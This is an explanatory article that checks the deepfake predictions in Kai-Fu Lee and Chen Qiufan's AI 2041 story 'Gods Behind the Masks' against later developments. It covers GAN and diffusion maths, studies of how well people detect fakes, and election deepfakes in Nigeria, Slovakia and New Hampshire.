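# The deepfake predictions in AI 2041's "Gods Behind the Masks" and what has happened since

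## What did the story and Lee's commentary predict?

A deepfake is an image, recording or video made or altered with AI to show something that did not happen, usually involving a real person. "Gods Behind the Masks" is a short story about a young man who makes deepfakes in Lagos, Nigeria, in 2041. It is the second chapter of *AI 2041: Ten Visions for Our Future*, a book published in September 2021 that pairs each of its ten stories with a commentary on the technology in it. Chen Qiufan, a Chinese science fiction novelist who once worked at Google, wrote the stories. Kai-Fu Lee, a computer scientist who ran Google China before founding a venture capital firm, wrote the commentaries.

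According to *AI 2041*, Lee began with a "technology map", a projection of when each technology would mature, how long it would take to gather the data for it, and how easily companies could build products on it. Chen then invented characters and plots to fit. Lee writes that the stories rest on technologies with "a greater than 80-percent likelihood" of arriving within twenty years, and that he mostly extrapolated from existing technology and avoided guessing at fundamental breakthroughs. Robbins (2021), in *Exploring Humanity's Many Possible AI Futures*, a review for the magazine The World of Chinese, counted over 70 such innovations in Lee's introduction.

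That is an unusually firm number for a book with so much fiction in it, though it leaves room for error. At exactly 80 percent each, about fourteen of seventy innovations would fail to arrive, and Lee concedes that he may have overestimated or underestimated some. The figure also applies to technologies, not their uses, and much of the deepfake chapter is about uses. In *How AI Will Completely Change the Way We Live*, an essay for Time, Lee (2021) more cautiously called the book a "thought experiment".

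### The story

The fullest published summary of the plot is *AI 2041*, by a blogger at tianpan.co. In the story, young people in Lagos wear masks, partly as fashion and partly to defeat the facial recognition cameras on every corner. Amaka, a programmer and video producer who specialises in deepfakes, gets an anonymous email about a job and goes to the interview in a 3D-printed butterfly mask. His contact, Ljele, turns out to be a front for Igbo Glory, a group that represents the Igbo, one of Nigeria's ethnic communities. The group wants undetectable fake videos that will turn public opinion in its favour. If Amaka refuses, it will release a deepfake of him kissing another man in a nightclub, which could put him in prison under Nigeria's laws against homosexuality. Robbins describes Amaka as gay, so the fake video would expose something true about him.

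Amaka is ambitious but fears his work will incite violence. He dreams of FAKA, an online avatar of Fela Kuti, the late Nigerian musician and activist, and the dream makes him think about honesty and deception. In the end he takes off his mask, confronts the group and turns the job down.

Accounts differ on the target of the commissioned fake. In the tianpan.co summary, the target is a prominent politician who appears to admit to scandalous behaviour. A reader on the review site BookWyrm describes a plan to discredit a masked political group. According to All Global News' *AI 2041*, the client wants a video of a dead celebrity that can fool automated scanners and government facial recognition as well as human viewers. All three could be partial descriptions of FAKA, who wears a dead musician's face, but that is a guess.

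Chen writes in the book's introduction that, for him, the greatest value of science fiction is raising questions, not answering them. Lee did set out to predict, so a plot detail counts as a prediction only where he endorses it.

### Six claims

Lee's predictions about deepfakes come from his commentary, an interview and a foreword. The commentary fills about twelve pages and also covers computer vision and biometrics. Readers have copied several of its passages onto Goodreads' *AI 2041 Quotes*. Shortly before the book came out, Lee gave the interview to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, which published it as *2041 envisioned*. He wrote the foreword in the summer of 2023 for the 2024 paperback. Together, the three sources contain six claims.

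1. Deepfakes rest on generative adversarial networks, or GANs. (Commentary.) A GAN is a pair of neural networks that train against each other, one making fakes and the other trying to spot them. Lee calls them the "forger" and the "detective" in the passage on Goodreads. He wrote it in the present tense, as a description of 2021, but Amaka is still working with GANs in 2041, and Lee supplied the technical side of the plots.

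2. People can barely spot deepfakes, and computers will struggle too. (Interview.) Lee told ITU that human eyes had already reached this point. Software would have "a hard time telling" as well, and its success would depend on computing power, in an arms race between "bad guys and good guys".

3. Forgers will be able to fake anything digital. (Commentary and interview.) Lee's list on Goodreads runs from online video and recorded speech to security camera footage and "courtroom evidence video". The ITU interviewer had defined deepfakes narrowly, as AI-generated images that replace one person with the likeness of another, and Lee widened this at once to audio and video. He also called their appearance in courtroom evidence "a likely path". That goes a step beyond the commentary: a technology that could forge evidence is one thing, and forged evidence in an actual trial is another.

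4. People will use fakes for political manipulation and blackmail. (Story, interview and 2023 foreword.) Lee told ITU that people were already using deepfakes "to sling mud online". In the foreword he warned that AI could become "a Cambridge Analytica on steroids", after the consultancy that used Facebook data in political campaigns, and that earlier election interference "will be dwarfed". He referred readers to chapter 2 for this, which amounts to an endorsement of the political side of Chen's plot. The warning is broader than deepfakes, though. It concerns any AI system that adjusts its message to the person it is trying to persuade, and such a system may need no fake video at all. Blackmail has weaker support. It drives the story, and a summary on PupuWeb lists it among the uses of deepfakes, but a summary site is thin ground for crediting Lee with a forecast.

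5. Anti-deepfake software will become as routine as antivirus software, though some fakes will get through. (Commentary and interview.) The review on getAbstract gives this as a prediction for 2041. Lee's own words to ITU were closer to advice: scanners "must be built into all websites", and since some fakes would slip past them anyway, "we need to get used to it". He wanted governments, hospitals and major news organisations in particular to control the quality of what users upload to their sites.

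6. The lasting remedy is to authenticate recordings at the moment of capture, but this will take about twenty years or longer. (Commentary and interview.) In the scheme that Goodreads users quote, every camera and phone would register each photo and video on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard to alter afterwards, and websites would require that record before they displayed the file. Lee wrote that this would "eliminate deepfakes". He also wrote that it "will not arrive by 2041", because every device would have to adopt it and because blockchains would have to become much faster.

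The two versions of the sixth claim differ slightly. Lee told ITU that replacing every camera and phone would take 20 years, which means by 2041, not after it, and he named no particular technology. A reader's notes on the chapter, Principus' *Kai-Fu Lee*, mention "blockchain or equivalent technology". The core of the claim is therefore authentication at capture, and a scheme that relied on digital signatures would count as a version of it. C2PA, an open standard for attaching signed records of origin to files, is the obvious candidate.

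Both remedies, the scanner and the authenticated camera, are technical, which reflects Lee's general view. In an essay for the Next Big Idea Club, also titled *AI 2041*, he listed deepfakes among the problems that AI researchers would largely solve themselves. He compared them to electrocution, for which the best answer was the circuit breaker rather than a ban on electricity, though he granted that regulation was needed too. In Chen's story, however, no device rescues anybody. The man who could make the fake refuses to, so it never appears.

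### How reviewers received the book

The book did well. Its publisher, Penguin Random House, cites best-of-the-year lists in the Wall Street Journal, the Washington Post and the Financial Times, and Goodreads users gave it an average of 3.84 out of 5 over about 5,500 ratings. *Gary K. Wolfe Reviews AI 2041*, in the science fiction magazine Locus, is favourable, although Wolfe is usually sceptical of books that match stories with "science fact" essays. He writes that Lee covers AI's potential and Chen uncovers the problems, but that much of the book seems designed to celebrate AI. V. "Juggy" Jagannathan, an AI researcher who reviewed the book in 3M Health Information Systems' *AI Talk*, took the Lagos story to be about how manipulated media can shape a population's opinions and behaviour, and called it "a turbo-charged version of what we witness today".

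Critics thought the book was promoting AI. Hernandez, in *The Digital Age of Enlightenment*, found the collection "more interested in AI boosterism than real inquiry" and complained that Lee and Chen dismissed the worst futures as mere worst cases. SOAS's abstract for *AI 2041*, a university panel with Chen, reports the harsher charge that the collaboration deliberately promoted a techno-utopia and rationalised the exploitation of data. One panellist, the literary scholar Virginia Conn, had reviewed the book under the title "The Tyranny of Neutrality in 'AI 2041'".

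Lee was openly optimistic, partly for tactical reasons. *Twenty Years From Now* (Parsons, 2021) describes an October 2021 event at the Computer History Museum where Lee argued that too much negativity about AI could bring on the bad outcomes people feared. Chen writes in the introduction that he set out to challenge the dystopian stereotype. Lee also invests in AI companies, and by the time of the 2023 foreword he was starting his own.

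The charge of boosterism fits the deepfake chapter less well than it fits the rest of the book, because Lee says there that scanners would miss some fakes and that the real cure would not arrive by 2041. Robbins, whose review is mostly favourable, credits Lee with directing attention to deepfakes among other ethical problems. More tellingly, Robbins faults the book for leaving out corrupt and self-serving tyrants who would use AI tools themselves. Lee's foreword has the same gap, since it presents governments as the side that struggles against "bad actors". A BookWyrm reader wrote more bluntly that the predictions lacked political analysis and were unlikely to age well.

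### How to judge a forecast for 2041

By December 2026, about a quarter of the twenty years had passed, so it is too early to call the claims simply right or wrong. We can ask whether change is happening through the mechanism Lee described and in the direction he expected, how fast it is happening, and what he left out.

The first two claims depend most on mechanism. If another technique displaced GANs, claim 1 would no longer describe how people make deepfakes, but the other five claims could still hold because none of them depends on how the forger's software works. Claim 2 has its own mechanism, that computing power decides the contest between forgers and detectors. If fakes made on a cheap laptop regularly beat a well-funded detector, that would count against claim 2, even if detection proved as hard as Lee said.

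The direction of change is easier to observe, but predicting it correctly can make a forecaster look more skilled than they are. Almost anyone in 2021 would have guessed that fakes would improve. Claim 6 is partly a prediction that something will not happen, so that part comes true if everyone does nothing. Signs of partial progress are more informative, such as whether manufacturers have begun to build authentication into cameras and phones and whether websites make any use of it. Claim 4 is ambiguous because Lee gave no unit for "dwarfed". It might refer to the number of fakes in circulation, the number of people who saw them or the number of votes they changed, and any of these could easily rise without the others.

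In the Time essay, Lee wrote that people often overestimate what technology can do in five years and underestimate what it can do in twenty. By that rule, a sound forecast for 2041 should look a little premature in 2026. If the world of the story has largely arrived already, Lee was right about the direction but wrong about the speed, and a reader who planned around his dates would have prepared too late. He partly conceded this in the 2023 foreword, writing that even he could not have known how explosive the change would be. He also remarked that Runway and Metaphysic, two start-ups whose tools generate images, videos and deepfakes, could have come from the book.

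None of the six claims covers fraud or sexual images of people who are not famous. This doesn't show that Lee overlooked sexual deepfakes altogether, because the PupuWeb summary refers to the deepfake pornography of celebrities that flooded porn sites in 2019. The chapter may have included that harm as background without making it part of the forecast.

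## Did the technology develop as Lee expected?

Lee's first claim was that deepfakes rely on GANs. Most people who followed the subject in 2021 would have agreed, but researchers had already found a better method, diffusion, and the best-known image and video generators now use it. The fakes also improved faster than the story's 2041 setting suggests. In several recent experiments, ordinary people could tell real from fake only about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

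### The forger and the detective

The network that Lee calls the forger is the generator, $G$, which turns a list of random numbers $z$ into an image. His detective is the discriminator, $D$, which takes an image $x$ and outputs the probability that it came from the training data. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, set the two networks against each other with one formula:

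$$\min_G \max_D V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

The first term is high when the discriminator rates real images as probably real, and the second is high when it rates fakes as probably fake. Training pushes the discriminator to raise the total and the generator to lower it. The generator can do this only through the second term, since it has no influence on the real images. Each round of training has three steps:

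1. The program draws a batch of random inputs, runs them through the generator to get fakes, and draws an equally large batch of real images.
2. It adjusts the discriminator's weights slightly to raise the total.
3. It draws new random inputs and adjusts the generator's weights slightly, so that the discriminator rates the fakes as more likely to be real.

Goodfellow and colleagues compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to police. In the PupuWeb summary, the forger studies pictures of dogs, draws one of its own and sends it to the detective for correction, repeating this millions of times. The cycle is correct, but in the 2014 design the generator is never given real pictures and gets all its information about dogs through the discriminator's ratings. The error probably comes from the summary rather than the chapter, because in Principus' notes on the chapter the detective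 makes the comparison with genuine pictures.

In theory, with networks of unlimited capacity, the game ends when the generator reproduces the distribution of the training data exactly and the discriminator outputs ½ for every input, but training was unstable in practice. Each network's score depends on the other network's weights, which it cannot change, so *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) describes training as a game rather than an ordinary optimisation problem.

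Training can fail if either network gets too far ahead of the other. If the discriminator does, the generator stops improving. For example, if the discriminator gives a fake a 1 percent chance of being real ($D = 0.01$), the slope of $\log(1-D)$ is only about −1, so a slightly better fake hardly changes the generator's score. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggested maximising $\log D$ instead, which has a slope of 100 at the same point. If the generator gets too far ahead, it may produce nearly the same image whatever the input, a failure they called "the Helvetica scenario".

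### Diffusion

Diffusion has no detective. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, added random noise to real images in 1,000 small steps, until almost nothing of the original remained, and trained a network to reverse the process. Each step shrinks the pixel values slightly and adds a little noise:

$$x_t = \sqrt{1-\beta_t}\,x_{t-1} + \sqrt{\beta_t}\,\epsilon$$

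Here $x_t$ is the image after $t$ steps and $\epsilon$ is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The amount of noise, $\beta_t$, rises from 0.0001 at the first step to 0.02 at the last.

Take a pixel with a brightness of 204 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Ho and colleagues rescale brightness to run from −1 to 1, which puts this pixel at 0.6. If the random draw is 1.2, the first step gives

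$$\sqrt{0.9999} \times 0.6 + \sqrt{0.0001} \times 1.2 \approx 0.612,$$

or about 205.5 on the usual scale, a change that nobody would notice. The steps add up, though, and a second formula gives the result of any number of them at once:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The quantity $\bar\alpha_t$ is the product of all the values of $1-\beta$ up to step $t$. After 500 steps it is about 0.079, so a draw of 1.2 gives 0.28 × 0.6 + 0.96 × 1.2 ≈ 1.32, which is mostly noise. After all 1,000 steps, the original pixel's weight is below 0.01.

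For training, the program picks an image, a step and some noise at random, and the network estimates the noise from the noisy image. The loss is the squared error of that estimate, $\epsilon_\theta$:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t) \rVert^2\right]$$

If the network estimates 1.0 for our pixel when the draw was 1.2, the squared error is 0.04. Training only has to reduce this error, and there is no opposing network that can get too far ahead.

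To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise and works backwards, one step at a time:

$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\beta_t}}\left(x_t - \frac{\beta_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\right) + \sigma_t z$$

It subtracts part of the estimated noise and, except at the last step, adds fresh noise $z$, scaled by $\sigma_t$. Removing all the estimated noise at once would magnify small errors in the estimate. At step 500, the estimate of 1.0, when the actual noise was 1.2, would give an original pixel value of about 1.28, brighter than pure white, instead of the true 0.6.

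The process described so far produces a random image that resembles the training set. A forger who wants a particular image needs a network that also takes a text prompt. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) added layers that connect the words to parts of the image. They also ran diffusion on a compressed version of the image, which greatly reduced the computing power needed. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022) describes a way to strengthen the effect of a condition such as a prompt. At each step, the program estimates the noise once with the condition and once without it, then exaggerates the difference. For example, if the estimates are 0.9 without the prompt and 1.0 with it, the program might triple the difference of 0.1 and add it to 0.9, giving 1.2. Exaggerating the difference more makes the images match the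 prompt more closely but vary less.

### What Lee could have known

*Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (Dhariwal and Nichol, 2021) appeared in May 2021, four months before *AI 2041* came out. It used a measure called FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images. Lower scores are better. Its diffusion models scored 2.97 on a standard set of small photographs. On larger ones, they matched BigGAN-deep, a leading GAN, with as few as 25 passes through the network per image. In June 2020, a diffusion model by Ho and colleagues had already scored 3.17 on a simpler test, just ahead of 3.26 for a version of StyleGAN2, another leading GAN.

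So Lee could have known, but only an unusually alert reader would have rewritten the chapter. The manuscript was probably close to final by May, and researchers themselves took time to change their view. In March 2022, Cohen and Giryes (2022) still called GANs "currently the leading method" in *Generative Adversarial Networks*. Two years before the book, Fortune (2019) had reported that GANs were behind most deepfakes. Lee and Chen (2021) named GANs in the heading of the commentary, at least in the German edition, so they were not mentioning the technique only in passing.

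The claim was incomplete even for its time. A primer hosted by NYU names autoencoders as well as GANs. An autoencoder compresses a picture into a short code and rebuilds the picture from it. A forger who trains one on pictures of two people can put the first person's expression on the second person's face.

The mistake also affects how we should read Lee's arms race between forgers and detectors. That race is part of how a GAN is trained, since its generator improves only by fooling a detector. Diffusion models came to produce better forgeries without having to fool any detector during training.

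### What a forger needs now

According to the NYU primer, making a deepfake photo or video typically meant feeding hundreds or thousands of images into a network. Amaka, who makes his living from this kind of skill in 2041, would have found much less demand for it by 2025.

Still images changed first, in 2022, when DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion opened to the public and anyone could make a picture by describing it. Stable Diffusion grew out of work by Rombach and colleagues, and its makers released the model itself, so people could run and modify it on their own computers.

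Video took longer. *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Karim and Kim, 2025) traces its development from two 2022 research systems that generated clips from text, Google's Imagen Video and Meta's Make-A-Video, to Google's Veo 3, which adds background sound and lip-synced dialogue. Veo 3 came out in May 2025, and OpenAI's Sora 2, which also generates sound, followed that September. Some generators now produce video faster than it plays. LTX-Video can generate five seconds of video in two seconds on a data-centre processor. *2026 will be the year you get fooled by a deepfake* (Lyu, 2025) attributes the gain in realism to models that separate a person's identity from their movements. Faces stay stable from frame to frame, without the flicker and warping around the eyes and jaw that used to reveal fakes.

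Voice cloning now needs only a few seconds of audio, according to Lyu, who runs a media forensics laboratory at the University at Buffalo. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned the voices of 220 people from two recorded answers each. They used ElevenLabs, a commercial service that offers instant cloning for as little as $5 a month.

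Live face swapping is also possible, with some trade-offs. *DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking* (2025) compares DeepFaceLive, which used a ready-made model of each celebrity, with FaceShifter, which needs only one picture. FaceShifter gave worse results at high resolution and ran slightly too slowly for live use, taking 11 to 12 minutes to process a ten-minute video. The tests in *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026) ran live swaps through a webcam feed on one machine with a gaming graphics card. The face swaps in *What I See is What I Hear* (2026) needed only one photograph of the target, as with FaceShifter. They used InSwapper, the model inside a real-time package that its sellers market to fraudsters.

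Some of these tools still use GANs. The researchers who made those InSwapper fakes sharpened the faces with GPEN ("GAN prior embedded network"). In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) tested 138 speech systems, including VITS, which contains a GAN, and XTTS, which uses part of VITS. *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* (2026), a news item from the Australian National University (ANU), shows four faces from StyleGAN3, another GAN. Researchers have also combined GANs with diffusion models, as in *Tackling the Generative Learning Trilemma with Denoising Diffusion GANs* (2021). Claim 1 is therefore out of date for pictures and video made from a prompt, but partly true of face swaps and synthetic speech.

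### Can people still tell?

Still faces are probably the hardest to judge. Lancaster University's *AI faces trusted more than faces of real people warn researchers* describes an early experiment in which 169 people judged 96 faces and got 58.4 percent right. Researchers at UNSW Sydney and ANU later tested 125 people, including 36 "super-recognisers", who are exceptionally good at recognising faces. Even the super-recognisers did only slightly better than chance, according to Neuroscience News' *Uncanny Average*. Gilbert (2026), in *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds*, reports that many people rely on outdated clues, such as distorted teeth and messy backgrounds. AI-generated faces now stand out, if at all, for being too symmetrical and average.

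Training people to look for flaws has had modest results. In an experiment described in PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Faces Fool Most People, But Photo Training Improves Detection* (2025), super-recognisers scored 64 percent after a short lesson, but typical participants scored only 51 percent. *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces* (Dawel, George and colleagues, 2026) had people attend to their overall impression of a face instead, which worked, according to ANU's news item. People do little better with photographs in general. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), 165 people correctly identified 54 percent of a mixture of real photographs and Midjourney images, chosen to be difficult.

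Listeners mistook voice clones for the person copied more often than they mistook them for real recordings. Barrington and colleagues played 304 listeners two clips and asked whether the same person was speaking. When one clip was a clone of the speaker in the other, listeners said yes about 80 percent of the time. They rarely confused two real people with similar voices, so the clones did capture the speaker's identity. Another 300 listeners heard single clips and judged whether each was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 60.8 percent of the clones and 67.4 percent of the real voices.

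Müller and Choong found almost the same figure for commercial voices, 61.3 percent, in an online game with 1,768 players. The figure was about 75 percent for some older types of speech system. Across all systems, players caught 71.2 percent of fakes, barely down from 72.9 percent in a similar 2021 study, but accuracy on genuine recordings fell from 72.7 to 64.1 percent. They conclude that people have grown suspicious of real speech, but two of their three collections of genuine speech are newer than the 2021 study, so harder clips could explain part of the drop.

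*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) reports the most alarming voice result: participants told AI voices from human ones in mock scam calls with 37.5 percent accuracy, well below chance. It is also the weakest result, because the study had only 22 participants and the human speakers read scripts with the "ums" already written in, which may have made them sound artificial.

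The recent video study with the largest sample is *Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026). In November 2025, it showed 973 US adults 18 silent clips each, half of them from Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney. Participants were right 62.5 percent of the time and, on average, overestimated their rank in the group by 12.8 percentile points. The least accurate quarter expected to score 59 percent but scored 45.

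Sarfraz and colleagues got a similar average, 60 percent, from 87 people, but the results varied widely between techniques. Viewers detected 79 percent of the clips that LTX-Video animated from a still image and only 43 percent of those that Veo 3 made from text. Each technique had its own model and only six clips, so the gap may be due to the models. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026), reviewers judged about 16,000 clips from nine generators and correctly labelled them as generated 60.3 percent of the time. They could answer "uncertain", which counted as a miss, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the others.

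Lyu writes that synthetic media have become "indistinguishable from authentic recordings for ordinary people". That isn't quite what the experiments show, since most groups still do better than chance at telling real from fake. But a forger doesn't need to fool everyone, and fakes that fool ordinary viewers much of the time had arrived by 2025, sixteen years before the story takes place. Lee's 2021 remark that human eyes could barely tell the difference was about right for still faces at the time.

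Some fakes still fail fairly often. Longer voice clips are easier to catch than short ones, and a live face swap tends to break down when the forger and the target differ in gender or ethnic group. The kind of fake that Amaka's clients want, a known public figure saying something damaging, may be among the harder ones to make convincing. Barrington and colleagues cite a large study in which people told real political speeches from fabricated ones at least 80 percent of the time, and they point out that listeners know such speakers unusually well. But knowing the speaker is not a reliable defence. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) describes an experiment in which listeners heard the cloned voice of a professor they knew and recognised it as a clone only 37 percent of the time.

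## What have deepfakes been used for, and what harm have they done?

Lee's third claim was that forgers would be able to fake anything digital, and his fourth was that people would use fakes for political manipulation and blackmail. Fakes have since appeared in election campaigns, company video calls and at least one courtroom. But nobody has shown that a deepfake decided an election. The clearest harm has come from fraud and sexual images, which none of his six claims covers.

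### Nigeria

On 24 February 2023, the day before Nigeria's presidential election, a recording spread on Twitter and WhatsApp in which the candidate Atiku Abubakar, a former vice-president, seemed to plot with two allies to rig the vote. The recording was clearly fake, but it may not have been made with AI. Shibayan (2023), in *Viral audio of Atiku, Tambuwal and Okowa plotting to rig election*, called it a deepfake but described an older method, in which someone had cut up existing speeches and joined the pieces. The conversation was incoherent, the background noise varied, and the voice that said "rig" belonged to none of the three men. CDD Fact Check's *Audio of Atiku, Okowa, Tambuwal planning with INEC to rig elections* also described old clips joined together. An expert quoted by Leadership (2023), a Nigerian newspaper, thought instead that AI had cloned the voices.

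A recording of another candidate, Peter Obi, is harder to judge. A Nigerian news site published it on 1 April 2023, five weeks after Obi came third in the presidential election and too late to affect that vote. In it, a man who sounds like Obi asks David Oyedepo, the founder of a large church, to win over Christian voters. He calls the election "a religious war" and repeatedly says "Yes, Daddy". *Obi’s camp in disarray over alleged phone conversation* (2023), from the Nigerian investigative newsroom ICIR, reports that one Obi spokesman defended the recording as a private conversation, another called it doctored, and his media office called it a deepfake. Oyedepo said he had never campaigned for anybody.

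Deepware, a detection tool that had rated the Atiku recording 97 percent fake, found no alteration in this one, though the ICIR noted doubts about how well the tool works. PRNigeria (2023) consulted three unnamed voice experts, who judged the voices genuine. It also confirmed that Obi was in the city of Onitsha just before the election, as the man in the recording says. But Obi had announced this on Twitter, so a forger could have known it. According to BusinessDay, there was no concrete evidence of fakery, and the recording had drawn 10.3 million views by 10 April. Obi threatened to sue but never did. Peoples Gazette (2025), the site that published the recording, reported that his spokesman later said Obi had chosen not to waste years in court. The evidence leans towards a genuine conversation, but none of it is conclusive.

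Some of the 2023 fakes were meant to help a candidate. In an interview with the Institute for Security and Technology, the Nigerian fact-checking specialist Hannah Ajakaiye recalled deepfakes in which Hollywood actors, Elon Musk and Donald Trump appeared to endorse Obi.

The best-documented fake from the campaign for the 16 January 2027 election is closer to Chen's plot. In May 2026, a TikTok account posted a video of the activist Martins Otse, known as VeryDarkMan, reacting to three voice notes. In them, President Bola Tinubu seemed to say that he would make insecurity worse in the South-East and that his party needed the violence to raise money. The South-East is the homeland of the Igbo, the community that Amaka's clients represent in the story.

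Dubawa's fact-check *The truth behind VDM’s purported voice note linked to President Tinubu* (2026) found the original video on Otse's Instagram account. In it, Otse was reacting to an old campaign clip about electricity, which someone later replaced with the voice notes. Dubawa also ran the notes through a detector made by Hiya, which scored them 45, 2 and 48 out of 100 for authenticity. Two genuine speeches by Tinubu scored 97 and 77. The notes also have broken sentences and no pauses for breath, which suggests that the voice is synthetic. The Instagram post proves that someone doctored the video, but the evidence for a synthetic voice is a little weaker because two of the three scores are near the middle of the scale.

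The presidency accused Otse of spreading the recording. In June, its spokesman announced that police had arrested another man, whom he accused of making it, according to P.M. News' *Man who fooled thousands with fake Tinubu’s voice has been arrested* (2026). Fact-checkers had already cleared Otse of creating the recording or sharing it first, as Agbo points out in *Suspect behind fake presidential voice recordings arrested* (2026). So the fake harmed both the president whose voice it copied and the activist whose video it used.

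Other fakes in this campaign exaggerate a candidate's support. allAfrica's *Tinubu's Aide Allegedly Shares Ai-Generated Image of Plateau Campaign Rally* (2026) reports that critics accused a presidential aide of posting an AI-generated image of a crowd, while other people's videos of the venue showed empty seats. Real footage has been used for the same purpose. Africa Check's *Video of Nigeria's APM Event Falsely Shared As Rally* (2026) traced footage of a supposed Atiku rally to a concert for a state governor. allAfrica's *Old Video Used to Falsely Claim Supporters of Nigerian Presidential Hopeful* (2026) reports that social media users passed off video of a 2022 march as a new one for Obi.

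Nigeria's preliminary voter register reportedly contains AI-generated photographs, duplicate names and dead voters, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria's Upcoming Election Marred by Rising AI Disinformation* (2026). The electoral commission is investigating and has announced a unit to detect deepfakes. If the reports are right, somebody has used synthetic faces to invent voters, a use unlike anything in the chapter. This could matter more than any attempt to persuade real voters.

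### Slovakia and New Hampshire

Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election of 30 September 2023, a video appeared in which Michal Šimečka, the leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to talk with the journalist Monika Tódová about rigging the vote. The video was crude, with still photographs for pictures and sound so poor that the maker added subtitles.

Kőváry Sólymos (2023), in *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax*, reconstructed how it spread on 28 September:

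- Someone created the file shortly after 10 a.m.
- At 12:05 p.m., Štefan Harabin, a former justice minister, forwarded it to his Telegram channel from a private account called "Gabika Ha". More than 13,000 people saw it there.
- At about 3 p.m., Peter Marček, a former member of parliament, posted it on Facebook, where his posts drew about 50,000 views.
- About an hour later, the police published a warning about AI fakes.
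- Shortly before 10 p.m., the news agency AFP published a fact-check, and Facebook labelled the video false that day.

The video had more than 100,000 views. It appeared during a two-day ban on campaigning, on the same day that Russia's foreign intelligence service accused the United States of manipulating the election. Slovak officials could not prove a connection between the two, and nobody has identified the forger.

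Šimečka's party lost to Smer, the party of Robert Fico, who opposed military aid to Ukraine. Exit polls had put Šimečka ahead, so some journalists asked whether this was the first election swung by a deepfake. De Nadal and Jančárik (2024), in *Beyond the deepfake hype*, doubt that the deepfake swung it. Fico's supporters were less willing to talk to pollsters, which probably made his party look weaker than it was. Only 18 percent of Slovaks trusted their government, and over half already believed false stories about election manipulation. *The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation* argues instead that the fake played "a key role" in mobilising disenchanted voters, but calls its analysis speculative.

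Smer's lead of about 148,000 votes favours the sceptics. Each voter who switches from one party to the other changes the gap by two, so the fake would have needed to switch about 74,000 people to account for the whole lead. That is most of its known audience, even if nobody watched twice and every viewer had planned to vote for Šimečka. Chain emails and private messages add an audience that nobody can count, so a smaller effect remains possible.

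The New Hampshire case is better understood because the person behind it confessed. Two days before the state's presidential primary of 23 January 2024, thousands of Democrats received a call in an AI-generated voice that resembled President Joe Biden's. The call told them to save their vote for November. *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* (Ramer, 2025) reports that Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had paid a magician $150 to make the recording. Kramer said he wanted to warn the country about AI. Biden won the primary anyway, as a write-in candidate.

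In June 2025, a jury acquitted Kramer of 11 charges of voter suppression and 11 of impersonating a candidate. His lawyers had argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll because the national party had not approved it. They also pointed out that the message never gave Biden's name and that Biden was not a declared candidate. None of these arguments depended on whether the voice was real, so the verdict doesn't show that the law permits cloning a politician's voice.

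Civil penalties went further. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telecoms, fined Kramer $6 million, and Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, settled for $1 million. Three voters and the League of Women Voters also sued. Kramer never responded to the suit, so a report to the US District Court (2025) recommended a default judgment against him on all four counts. In November 2025 the court ordered him to pay the voters $22,500. It also barred him from running similar schemes, according to Free Speech For People, a legal group that worked on the case. Kramer told Insurance Journal (2025) that he would not pay the voters, and he has also refused to pay the FCC.

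### How common are election fakes, and do they change votes?

Famous cases give a poor idea of what is typical. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) reviewed WIRED magazine's database of AI use in elections and found no intent to deceive in half the cases. Some Venezuelan journalists, for example, used AI presenters to protect themselves from the government. They also argued that forgers could have made most of the deceptive items cheaply without AI. The Nigerian concert video and the spliced Atiku recording fit that argument well, but the Tinubu voice notes fit it less well because such specific confessions would be hard to assemble from old speeches.

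The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, counted 16 viral fakes or pieces of AI disinformation during the 2024 British general election, and 11 in that year's European Parliament and French elections combined. It found no evidence that they had changed the results. Simon and Altay (2025) similarly conclude in *Don't Panic (Yet)* that older sources of influence mattered far more than generative AI in 2024 as a whole.

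These counts include only fakes that somebody noticed, so they miss convincing ones and those that stay in private chats. Hardly anyone has measured how fakes affect votes, so the lack of evidence of an effect is weak reassurance. Election results don't show how many people a fake influenced either. In December 2024, a false recording of Ghana's vice-president, Mahamudu Bawumia, insulting voters circulated days before he lost the presidential election, according to PolitiFact. In October 2025, a fake news bulletin showed Catherine Connolly withdrawing from Ireland's presidential race days before the vote, which she won easily.

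In his 2023 foreword, Lee feared that AI would tailor its persuasion to each person. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this fear in an experiment with 3,160 people. A chatbot covertly argued against their views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade people.

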